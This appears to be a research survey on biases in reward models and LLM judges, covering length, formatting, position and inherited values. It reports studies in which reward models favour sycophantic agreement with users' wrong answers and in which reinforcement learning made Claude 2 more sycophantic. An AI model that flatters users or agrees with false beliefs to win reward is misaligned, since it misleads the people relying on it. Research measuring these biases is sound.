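In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality of a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass usually grows with length, and they measured it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted from the prompt. Repeating a paragraph adds words but almost no entropy.

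Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write responses and to judge them against its own ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times left its information mass unchanged and pushed its win rate below 50 percent. Filling a response with broad, unrelated details while holding information mass roughly constant also pushed the win rate below 50 percent. Asking for a comprehensive answer raised both information mass and the win rate, and asking for a brief one lowered both. For this judge, length helped when it added information. The result may not carry over to reward models, which they did not test. Entropy is also a crude measure of useful information, since an invented side effect can be as unpredictable as a real one.

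Evidence from reward models suggests that some of the preference for length is worth keeping. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two ways to weaken the link between length and reward: balancing the training data and giving length its own output head. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

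### Where people and reward models disagree

A better test of the effect of length alone is to add words without adding content and see whether people and reward models react in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with counterfactual rewrites, which change one attribute of a response and keep everything else as close as possible. GPT-4o rewrote a response to have more of the attribute, then rewrote the result to have less of it. The researchers compared these two versions and left out the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per attribute. The reward models were four open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference data.

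For length, the instruction was to make the response longer but change nothing else. People preferred the longer version 33.7 percent of the time, while the reward models preferred it 60.1 percent of the time. With about 90 usable pairs, the human figure could be off by about 10 points either way, much less than the 26-point gap between people and the models. The human preference fits the result for GPT-4, which also marked down text that was longer but no more informative.

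Jargon produced a gap of the same size, with people preferring the more technical version 20.9 percent of the time and the reward models 47.5 percent. The models were therefore nearly neutral on jargon, while the raters clearly disliked it. The models' training data may explain this, because when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4 percent of the time.

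Vague responses, which touch on many aspects of a question without explaining any, did better with the reward models than with people. The models scored the vaguer version higher about 61 percent of the time, and their choice differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. This comparison is weaker than the others because the questions were about language-processing research and the three raters were the paper's own authors, who knew what the rewrites were meant to show.

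Structure is the exception, because the reward models and human raters favored it at nearly the same rate. The reward models preferred the more structured version, typically one with lists, 89.5 percent of the time, and they disagreed with the raters on only about one pair in seven. Removing this preference entirely would move the reward away from what these raters wanted.

### Formatting against correctness

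Even a preference that people share can do harm if it outweighs accuracy. None of the five HelpSteer scales covers formatting, so the effect of formatting on the score can end up in the residual.

The RM-Bench benchmark tests how style affects a reward model's preference for correct responses. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), each correct and each incorrect response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives an easy set, where the correct response has the richer style, a normal set, where the styles match, and a hard set, where the incorrect response has the richer style. The table compares three newer reward models with one that Wang and colleagues trained from Gemma 2 9B on an earlier Skywork dataset.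 The newer models' results come from their developers' report, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

| Reward model | Correct response has richer style | Same style | Incorrect response has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, earlier Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

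The Gemma model picks the wrong answer more often than the right one when the wrong answer looks better. Curating 26 million preference pairs for the newer family has greatly reduced this problem, at least in the Llama version. But all three newer models in the table, the same three that gave verbose solutions lower scores on GSM8K, still do better when style favours the correct response. Neither "biased towards length" nor "biased against length" describes any of them on both tests. RM-Bench also changes length and Markdown together in many of its pairs, so the overall figures can't show which matters more.

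In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 pairs of responses for each formatting pattern by removing only that pattern from responses that contained it. A judge indifferent to the pattern would prefer the version with it 50 percent of the time.

| Pattern | ArmoRM | FsfairX | OffsetBias | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 98% | 95.5% | 77.5% | 89.5% |
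| Lists | 50.5% | 68.5% | 84% | 75.8% |
| Links | 27% | 64.5% | 62% | 87.3% |
| Emoji | 55% | 15% | 28% | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 34.5% | 28.5% | 38% | 80.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo favours every pattern, but the three reward models agree only in favouring bold text and penalising exclamation marks. ArmoRM has almost no preference about lists, perhaps because it was trained on ratings of separate qualities. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to remove several other biases. After that training, its preference for bold text was weaker, but its preference for lists had risen from 68.5 to 84 percent.

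These percentages show how often a pattern wins but not by how much. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure the size of the effect as format bias, the score of a Markdown response minus the score of the same words in plain text. They try to shrink this gap by suppressing formatting features inside the network.

People share some of these preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that winning responses on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, had more bold text, lists and exclamation marks than losing ones. GPT-4's choices favoured the same features, usually more strongly, and also favoured emoji and links, which people did not. The human evidence is only a correlation, though, and models that give better answers may also use more bold text.

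Results for FsfairX show that such correlations can be misleading. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) sorted response pairs from the RewardBench benchmark by whether the better response had more or less of a given cue. FsfairX picked the better response 93 percent of the time when it had more paragraph breaks and 76 percent when it had fewer. For exclamation marks the figures were 91 and 71 percent, which suggests that they raise the score, yet in the rewrites FsfairX usually scored the version without them higher. Longer responses tend to contain more of every cue, so sorting by exclamation marks probably also sorts by length, and the same may be true of paragraph breaks.

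Sorting existing pairs can also miss a bias. Shinoda and colleagues found that GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, was almost equally accurate on RewardBench whether the better response was longer (89.9 percent) or shorter (89.3 percent). But on RM-Bench, its accuracy fell from 86.7 percent when style favoured the correct response to 45.7 percent when style favoured the incorrect one.

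Lamparth and colleagues list redundant whitespace among the biases reported in reward models. The extra space adds nothing, so any reward for it is spurious. Lists and bold text are harder to classify, since a list, for example, can help a reader find the steps in a recipe.

Very little data is enough to create a formatting preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every training pair that contained bold text or lists and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred bold text 57.5 percent of the time and lists 51 percent. They then added pairs in which the chosen response had the pattern and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, the preference rose to 88 percent for bold text and 77.5 percent for lists. For lists, 0.14 percent raised it to 71.5 percent. Training can reduce the loss on an added pair only by rewarding the pattern,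 because nothing else differs between the responses. The filtered data also had no pairs in which the response with the pattern was rejected. An ordinary dataset has some, so adding the same number of pairs would probably have less effect there.

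## Agreement with the user, expressed confidence and answer position

A program can measure length and formatting from a response alone, but to measure agreement it also needs the user's message. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and a confident tone similarly suits a right answer better than a wrong one. The order in which options or responses appear should never affect a score, but it often does.

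### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Work on how reward models encourage it mostly goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which response people had chosen, and were right for 71.3 percent of held-out pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

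Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most plausible, the sycophantic response scored higher 45 percent of the time. The 95 percent reflects more than agreement, because another reward model had picked each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 samples, while the bare corrections gave no detail.

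Best-of-N sampling with this reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 came to repeat such misattributions more often and to give more feedback slanted towards what the user liked. When the researchers placed a request for truthful answers at the start of each dialogue that the reward model scored, best-of-N sampling gave less sycophantic responses. The original scores therefore did not fully reflect the sycophancy the reward model could detect.

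Fein and colleagues isolated agreement by using very short answers. The user asks a multiple-choice question and adds "I think the answer is", followed by one of the options, and the reward model scores responses that state an option. Before adding the suggestion, the researchers scored the options without it and kept only the questions on which the model scored the correct option highest. This excluded cases in which a model might favour the user's wrong option only because it couldn't identify the right one. The table shows how often each of the five reward models from the length tests then favoured the user's suggestion.

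| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Ideally, a model would follow wrong suggestions 0 percent of the time and right ones 100 percent of the time. On more than half of its questions, one mild sentence from the user made the AllenAI model stop ranking its original answer first. DeBERTa's 63.3 percent is harder to interpret, because it favoured the correct answer only 60.2 percent of the time when the user suggested it, even though it had already ranked that answer first on all of these questions. The extra sentence apparently disturbs DeBERTa's scores whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Results also vary by subject. The Skywork Llama model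 followed wrong suggestions on 51 percent of maths questions but only 12 percent of questions from PlausibleQA, a general question-answering set.

The problem also appears with full responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in which a user held a false belief. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score. The procedure did not filter out prompts for which the reward model could not identify the correct answer, so factual errors may account for part of this result.

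### Why a flat penalty on agreement fails

A reward model should favor agreement when the user is correct, but it can't always detect when that is. Suppose it gives *a* points for a correct answer and *b* points for agreeing with the user. When the user is wrong, the correct answer scores higher than an agreeing one only if *a* is larger than *b*. Subtracting *b* from the score of every agreeing answer solves this, and when the user is right, the correct answer still scores *a* points higher than an incorrect one.

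The subtraction can lower accuracy on questions where the model can't recognise the right answer, so that *a* is zero. If users answer 80 percent of these correctly, a model that follows them is also right 80 percent of the time. After the subtraction, all the options score the same, so with four options the model does no better than 25 percent.

Reward models can benefit from a user's correct suggestion. On questions that the AllenAI model had ranked wrongly by itself, such a suggestion led it to the correct answer in 70 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. For the Skywork Llama model, the range was 27 to 50 percent. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement with the user from the models' internal representations, they also removed some of this useful agreement.

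Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that applies only when the user is wrong. The corrected score on those prompts is r − λA, where r is the original score, A is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and λ is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to identify false beliefs, which is much of what the reward model lacked.

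Preference data can teach a reward model to favor agreement with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses went along with users' claims. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

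Much of this preference is reasonable. For valid factual claims, the gaps were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points respectively. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, they were 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3, so the Chatbot Arena voters tended to reward agreement when they should not have. But even a dataset in which people endorse only valid claims could teach a reward model that agreement is good in general, just as the four pairs in the earlier toy example could teach it that long answers are good.

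Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in language models. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the result is only weak evidence about how reward models score agreement. Sharma and colleagues similarly observed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. They add that reinforcement learning should have removed the sycophancy if the reward model strongly penalised it, but the sycophancy remained.

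A correctness rating captures part of this problem, because responses that endorse false claims get a lower rating, but it doesn't capture the effect of the user's suggestion. "The answer is Sydney" is equally wrong whether or not the user has just proposed Sydney, so any increase in score from the proposal is part of the residual reward. But if the users in a dataset are mostly right, a regression will attribute some of that increase to correctness.

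Correctness ratings don't cover opinions or praise, which have no correct answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues included flattery in their counterfactual rewrites, for example by having a response call the user's question insightful. Reward models and people both preferred the flattering version about half the time, while general language models acting as judges preferred it 75 to 85 percent of the time. Reward models therefore seem to favor a flattering tone less than they favor agreement with a user's stated answer.

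### Expressed confidence

Fein and colleagues set out how a reward model that is capable at a task should rank confident and hedged answers. If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U an expression of uncertainty, then

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

A direct correct answer may score higher than a hedged one because it is more useful. A hedged correct answer should still score higher than any wrong answer, and a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning.

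One experiment tested the effect of expressed confidence by replacing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", keeping the question and answer the same. Hedging the correct answer lowered its win rate against a direct wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On maths questions, the Skywork Llama model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected by chance.

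The models also penalise hedging when the answer is wrong. On the same maths questions, the four newer models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in 0.7 to 5.6 percent of cases. Across all five models and four datasets, only the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA preferred the hedged version more than half the time (62.6 percent).

The Skywork Llama model penalised hedging on MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, even where it had failed to identify the right answer. It scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one 99.7 percent of the time on questions it had ranked correctly and 98.6 percent on those it had not. On PlausibleQA, the AllenAI model's figures were 84.6 and 23.5 percent, so a reward model's preference for confident answers can depend on whether it can identify the right one.

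Stated confidence also affects which responses reward models prefer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added random confidence scores to responses from RewardBench, using 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. ArmoRM consistently preferred the high-confidence copy of a response to an otherwise identical low-confidence copy, whether the response was good or bad. When the good response had a low score and the bad response a high one, the model chose the bad response much more often than it did without scores.

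Fein and colleagues adapted this into a test of calibration, or how well stated confidence matches correctness. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first. They also attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label scored best. The two records will correlate if the model favours high confidence mainly on questions where it ranks the correct answer first. If it favours high confidence on every question, its preferred label can't be used to tell whether it ranks the correct answer first.

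The correlation was 0.35 for the Skywork Llama model, 0.27 for the AllenAI model, 0.18 for the larger Skywork Qwen model, 0.07 for the smaller one, and zero for DeBERTa. The Skywork Llama model was the best calibrated on this test but almost always penalised hedging on MMLU, so its response to a confidence label is evidently a poor predictor of its response to an ordinary hedge.

None of the five HelpSteer scales measures whether a response's confidence is justified. A hedged answer and a direct one contain the same facts, so their correctness ratings should be nearly equal. Helpfulness ratings may account for some of the penalty for hedging, since people have reason to want a clear answer, but they can't justify scoring a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

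An honesty rating would come closest to covering expressed confidence, but raters would struggle to apply it because they can't tell from the response whether "I'm not entirely sure" reflects the policy's actual uncertainty. The tests by Fein and colleagues use the reward model's own knowledge as a substitute for the policy's, but the two may differ.

### The order of options in a prompt

A standard reward model scores one response at a time, so its scores can't depend on which of two responses comes first. They can still depend on the order of options within the text it scores. If a user lists four laptops and asks which to buy, the score for recommending a particular laptop should not depend on the order of the list.

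Fein and colleagues tested the effect of answer position in two formats. In the first, the prompt listed options A to D, and the researchers moved the correct answer through all four positions. Moving the answer also changed the letter in the response, so the results could reflect a bias toward particular letters. The second format listed the options in a sentence without letters, with the correct one either first or last. The table gives the results in percentage points of accuracy, and a model unaffected by order would score close to zero throughout.

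| Reward model | Options A–D, standard deviation across positions: maths | Same: MMLU | Options in a sentence, gap between first and last: maths | Same: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

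The reported deviations range from 2 to 28 percent. DeBERTa favours the last option, and the other four models favour the first over the last. Order has almost no effect on the newer models on MMLU, but it does affect them on maths, where the options are bare numbers. Perhaps position has more influence when the options contain little other information.

### The order of two responses shown to a judge

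Some developers ask a general language model to compare two responses directly. Such a judge sees both at once, so it can favour a response because it comes first or second. Researchers detect this by presenting the same pair twice and swapping the order the second time. A judge that picks the first response both times has chosen by position, because the first response is a different text each time.

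Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran this test on summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. They held the summaries to a tenth of the article's length, so that length could not decide the comparison. Each of four judges compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, swapping the order of the summaries changed which one the judge chose in 24 to 53 percent of pairs.

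A judge that guessed at random would reverse half its verdicts when the summaries swap places, so establishing a preference for a position requires the direction of the reversals as well as their rate. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times on 52 percent of pairs and the second both times on 1 percent. Random guessing would give about 25 percent each. When the article came after the summaries, it picked the first both times on 7 percent of pairs and the second both times on 25.5 percent. Across the four judges and two layouts, the summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of eight cases, so a preference for the first response is not a fixed trait of a judge.

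Judges also differ in position bias under the same conditions. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the second in both orders on 68 pairs and the first on 38. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments of responses containing advertising, found an average swap error of 31 percent across eight judges, with every judge at 24 percent or higher.

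Position influences judges most when the responses are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compared judges with teachers who had chosen the easier of two texts for students, and found that most of the position bias occurred on close pairs. Zarei and colleagues similarly suggest that judges rely on position when they can't distinguish between two summaries. In their data, the pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more alike than the others, but nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, so their similarity couldn't vary much.

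The Bradley-Terry rule can include position as an extra term:

P(first response preferred) = sigmoid(s(q₁ − q₂) + β),

where q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of the two responses, s is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β is its preference for the first position. Suppose that s and β are both 1 and that one response is better by 1 point. The judge picks the better response 88 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. The average is 69 percent, compared with 73 percent for a judge with no position bias. An analysis that leaves out β will therefore mistake some of the bias for insensitivity to quality. In an example from *OSCAR* (2026), which adds such a term to rankings of AI models, the estimated sensitivity drops from 1 to 0.53 when the term is missing.

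Reordering options or responses doesn't change their correctness, honesty or helpfulness, so any effect of order falls entirely outside the named criteria. Position bias can also affect a reward model that scores one response at a time, if its training labels come from a judge that compares responses. If developers randomise the order, the judge's bias makes the labels noisier and shrinks the score gaps that the reward model learns. If one language model's responses always come first, the reward model can learn to reward whatever is distinctive about that model's writing.

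## Traces of the base model and the training data

A reward model's scores depend partly on which language model developers started from, whose responses and judgments they trained it on, and which random numbers set its starting weights. A reader can check a response for length, bold text or agreement with the user, but nobody could detect these other influences from one response and its score. Researchers find them mainly by comparing reward models that differ in one of these respects.

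### Values from the base model

Preference training only partly changes the language model that a reward model starts from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for what remains by scoring one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because a language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, researchers can score and rank every possible one-token answer. Earlier work used this method on two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

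To test whether this was a coincidence, Christian and colleagues used a psychologists' dictionary of words for agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "capability") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). They scored these words under 54 versions of the prompt with ten public reward models, six built on Llama (including ArmoRM and URM) and four on Gemma. The Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. When the prompt asked for the worst thing instead, both differences reversed. This suggests that the scores reflect what the words mean as answers, rather than a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the prompt.

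The effect is medium-sized. Even the Llama models had more communion words (such as "love") than agency words (such as "success") among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma models. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Llama models ranked authority words higher and Gemma models ranked loyalty words higher, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst.

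The ten models also differ in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues checked whether the base models already had the same leanings. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B did, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words as answers, and Gemma to communion words.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. They took the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solved it for the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2:

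r(x, y) = β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two models' probabilities for response y to prompt x, and c(x) is an arbitrary offset for the prompt. If Gemma answered "Freedom" 5 percent of the time and Llama 20 percent, the implied reward for "Freedom" would be 1.39β higher than for a word that both use equally often. The raw ratio can also be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. As a check, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words such as "duty" and "tradition", and the weighted measure put all ten at the top.

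For the "greatest thing" prompt, three sizes of Gemma 2 were compared with seven Llama 3 models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap mostly grew with model size, so the inherited difference is evidently not limited to small models.

The most direct test was to train new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference pairs, loss and settings, so that any consistent difference between them has to come from the base model. In training on about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the two models' rankings of agency and communion words differed most at the start. The difference shrank as the Gemma model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama model raised its scores for words like "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but they still differed.

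More data narrowed the gap further. Christian and colleagues trained other models on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, and found that mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset mattered little. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, still differed from the other two at the largest amount of data.

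Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers had used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values. The researchers' own runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so full fine-tuning might remove more of the inherited preference than those runs did.

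"Love" is no more correct or coherent an answer than "Freedom", so the five HelpSteer ratings would hardly differ between them, and most of the difference in their scores would end up in the residual reward. The KL penalty does little to limit this kind of preference. If developers build the policy and the reward model on the same base model, the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that already favours certain values, and the reward also favours them.

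### What reward models memorise

A reward model can memorise individual training pairs as well as learn general rules. High accuracy on a training pair does not show which happened, because the model might have ranked the pair correctly without training on it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) distinguishes the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation, which is the average probability that reward models give to the chosen response when the pair was in their training data, minus the average when it was not. If these averages are 0.95 and 0.30, the score is 0.65, and the models could get the pair right only by learning it. If they are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is only 0.05, because the pair was easy to predict without training on it.

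They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair was in 20 training sets and missing from five. Each subset included either all of a user's pairs or none of them, so the models couldn't learn a held-out user's tastes from that user's other choices. The reward models started from Llama 3.2 1B. The two datasets were PRISM, in which people from 38 countries compared responses from 21 language models, and the English part of Community Alignment, in which a single language model wrote all the responses.

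Verhoeven and colleagues then predicted each pair's memorisation score from 84 features of the responses and from the datasets' records about users and models. In PRISM, the best predictor was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models favoured the language models that people favoured on average, even on unseen pairs. When a person had chosen a response from a generally less popular language model, the reward models did much worse unless they had trained on that pair. They never saw the language models' names, so they must have picked up the difference from style. Favouring the style of a generally better model is a reasonable way to guess quality, but it penalises good answers written in a weaker model's style.

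Community Alignment has only one writer, so this cue was absent. The best predictor there was the strength of the human preference, followed by the user's background. The effect of background came mainly from users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ noticeably from others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators used to reach less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised a feature of how the data were collected.

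This conclusion is less certain than the one about writers. Education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that their effects can't be separated. A high memorisation score could also mean that these users chose less predictably, since a model can learn an unpredictable choice only by memorising it.

Stronger preferences raised the reward models' accuracy much more on pairs they had trained on than on held-out pairs. This is unexpected, because a reward model would ideally memorise close calls and handle obvious cases with general rules. The training loss partly explains the pattern in the PRISM models, since it required larger score gaps for stronger preferences. The Community Alignment models showed the same pattern without such a term, although the researchers had to estimate their strength of preference data from prompts that several users had answered.

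The models relied more on surface cues for unseen pairs. The table shows how much each group of features changed the reward models' predicted accuracy on average.

| Difference between the two responses | PRISM, trained on | PRISM, held out | Community Alignment, trained on | Community Alignment, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and related behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
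| Strength of human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Length and complexity had at least twice as much influence on held-out pairs. The models had learned that people usually choose the longer response, and they memorised the exceptions. In PRISM, the chosen response in the pairs with the highest memorisation scores was often brief, sometimes a single word. The models also favoured compliance by default and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal. But their accuracy on unseen pairs fell when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, so they did not favour every form of agreement.

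A regression of scores on ratings can therefore give different results for training responses and new ones. Memorised exceptions partly hide the model's reliance on length in the training data, so an estimate from that data would understate the reliance on length for responses that a policy writes later.

The reward models in these experiments probably memorised more than most deployed ones do. Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one. By the third, it had fallen from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community Alignment. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but the results at both sizes are weak evidence about far larger models.

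### The writing style of particular language models

PRISM records which model wrote each response. Fein and colleagues looked for a preference for particular writers without using such labels, by measuring how typical a response is of a given language model. They started from the log-probability that language model m assigns to response y, divided by the response's length in bytes:

s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y).

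Dividing by bytes makes models with different tokens comparable. This number is high for any predictable text, whoever wrote it, so they subtracted the median of the same quantity over a panel of other language models:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p.

If model m gives a 100-byte response a log-probability of −50 and the panel's median is −60, the relative likelihood is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, so the response is more typical of m than of the other models. If the styles don't differ in quality, the scores from a reward model unaffected by style should be uncorrelated with relative likelihood.

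Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses that 24 models wrote to real users' prompts and calculated each response's relative likelihood under ten language models. They then correlated these relative likelihoods with the responses' scores from the five reward models used in the length and sycophancy tests. The table shows five of the ten language models.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-2-7B |
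|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

The average absolute correlation across all ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. Every reward model also had individual correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in the responses' score rankings that it accounts for. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1 percent, 0.2 for 4 percent, and the largest measured, 0.37, for 14 percent. These shares can't be added up across language models because the ten measures overlap.

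The reward models do not consistently favour the style of their own base model. The smallest Skywork model slightly penalises text typical of its base, Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger Skywork Qwen model favours Llama-3.1-8B's style over its own base's. The three Skywork models, which share a training pipeline, have similar preferences among these styles despite their different bases. This suggests that the preference data matter more here than the base model.

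All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may favour styles that are common in their training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the DeBERTa model is older than Qwen2.5, which appeared in 2024. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may resemble older text that people liked, or it may be better. All five reward models gave lower scores to text typical of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, which would make sense if relative likelihood partly tracks quality. Fein and colleagues also calculated the correlations across all prompts together, so differences between prompts could contribute to them. The 4 to 16 percent is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of how much an individual model's style matters in itself.

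### Differences between seeds

Two reward models can differ even if they share a design, a base model and a dataset. Training uses random numbers, determined by a number called the seed, to set some of the starting weights and to order the data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues varied the seed in both pretraining and reward model training. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each pretrained model.

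On held-out pairs from the training distribution, these reward models were almost equally accurate. The standard deviation of their accuracy was less than one percentage point at every model size, both for Reddit summaries and for the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

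Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the best two of 16 responses may be about equally good, but the scores suggest that some of it is not. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen response clearly lower than reward models from the same run did. Part of its high score therefore came from something specific to one pretraining run, although the runs differed only in their seeds. The disagreement grew when the researchers trained a policy against one of the reward models, especially with a weak KL penalty.

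More recent studies vary only the seed for preference training, which takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reports three standard Bradley-Terry runs with accuracies of 74.3, 74.6 and 74.9 percent. The accuracies were similar, but the average size of the gap between two responses' scores differed by up to 8 percent between runs, which would slightly change a policy trained under a KL penalty.

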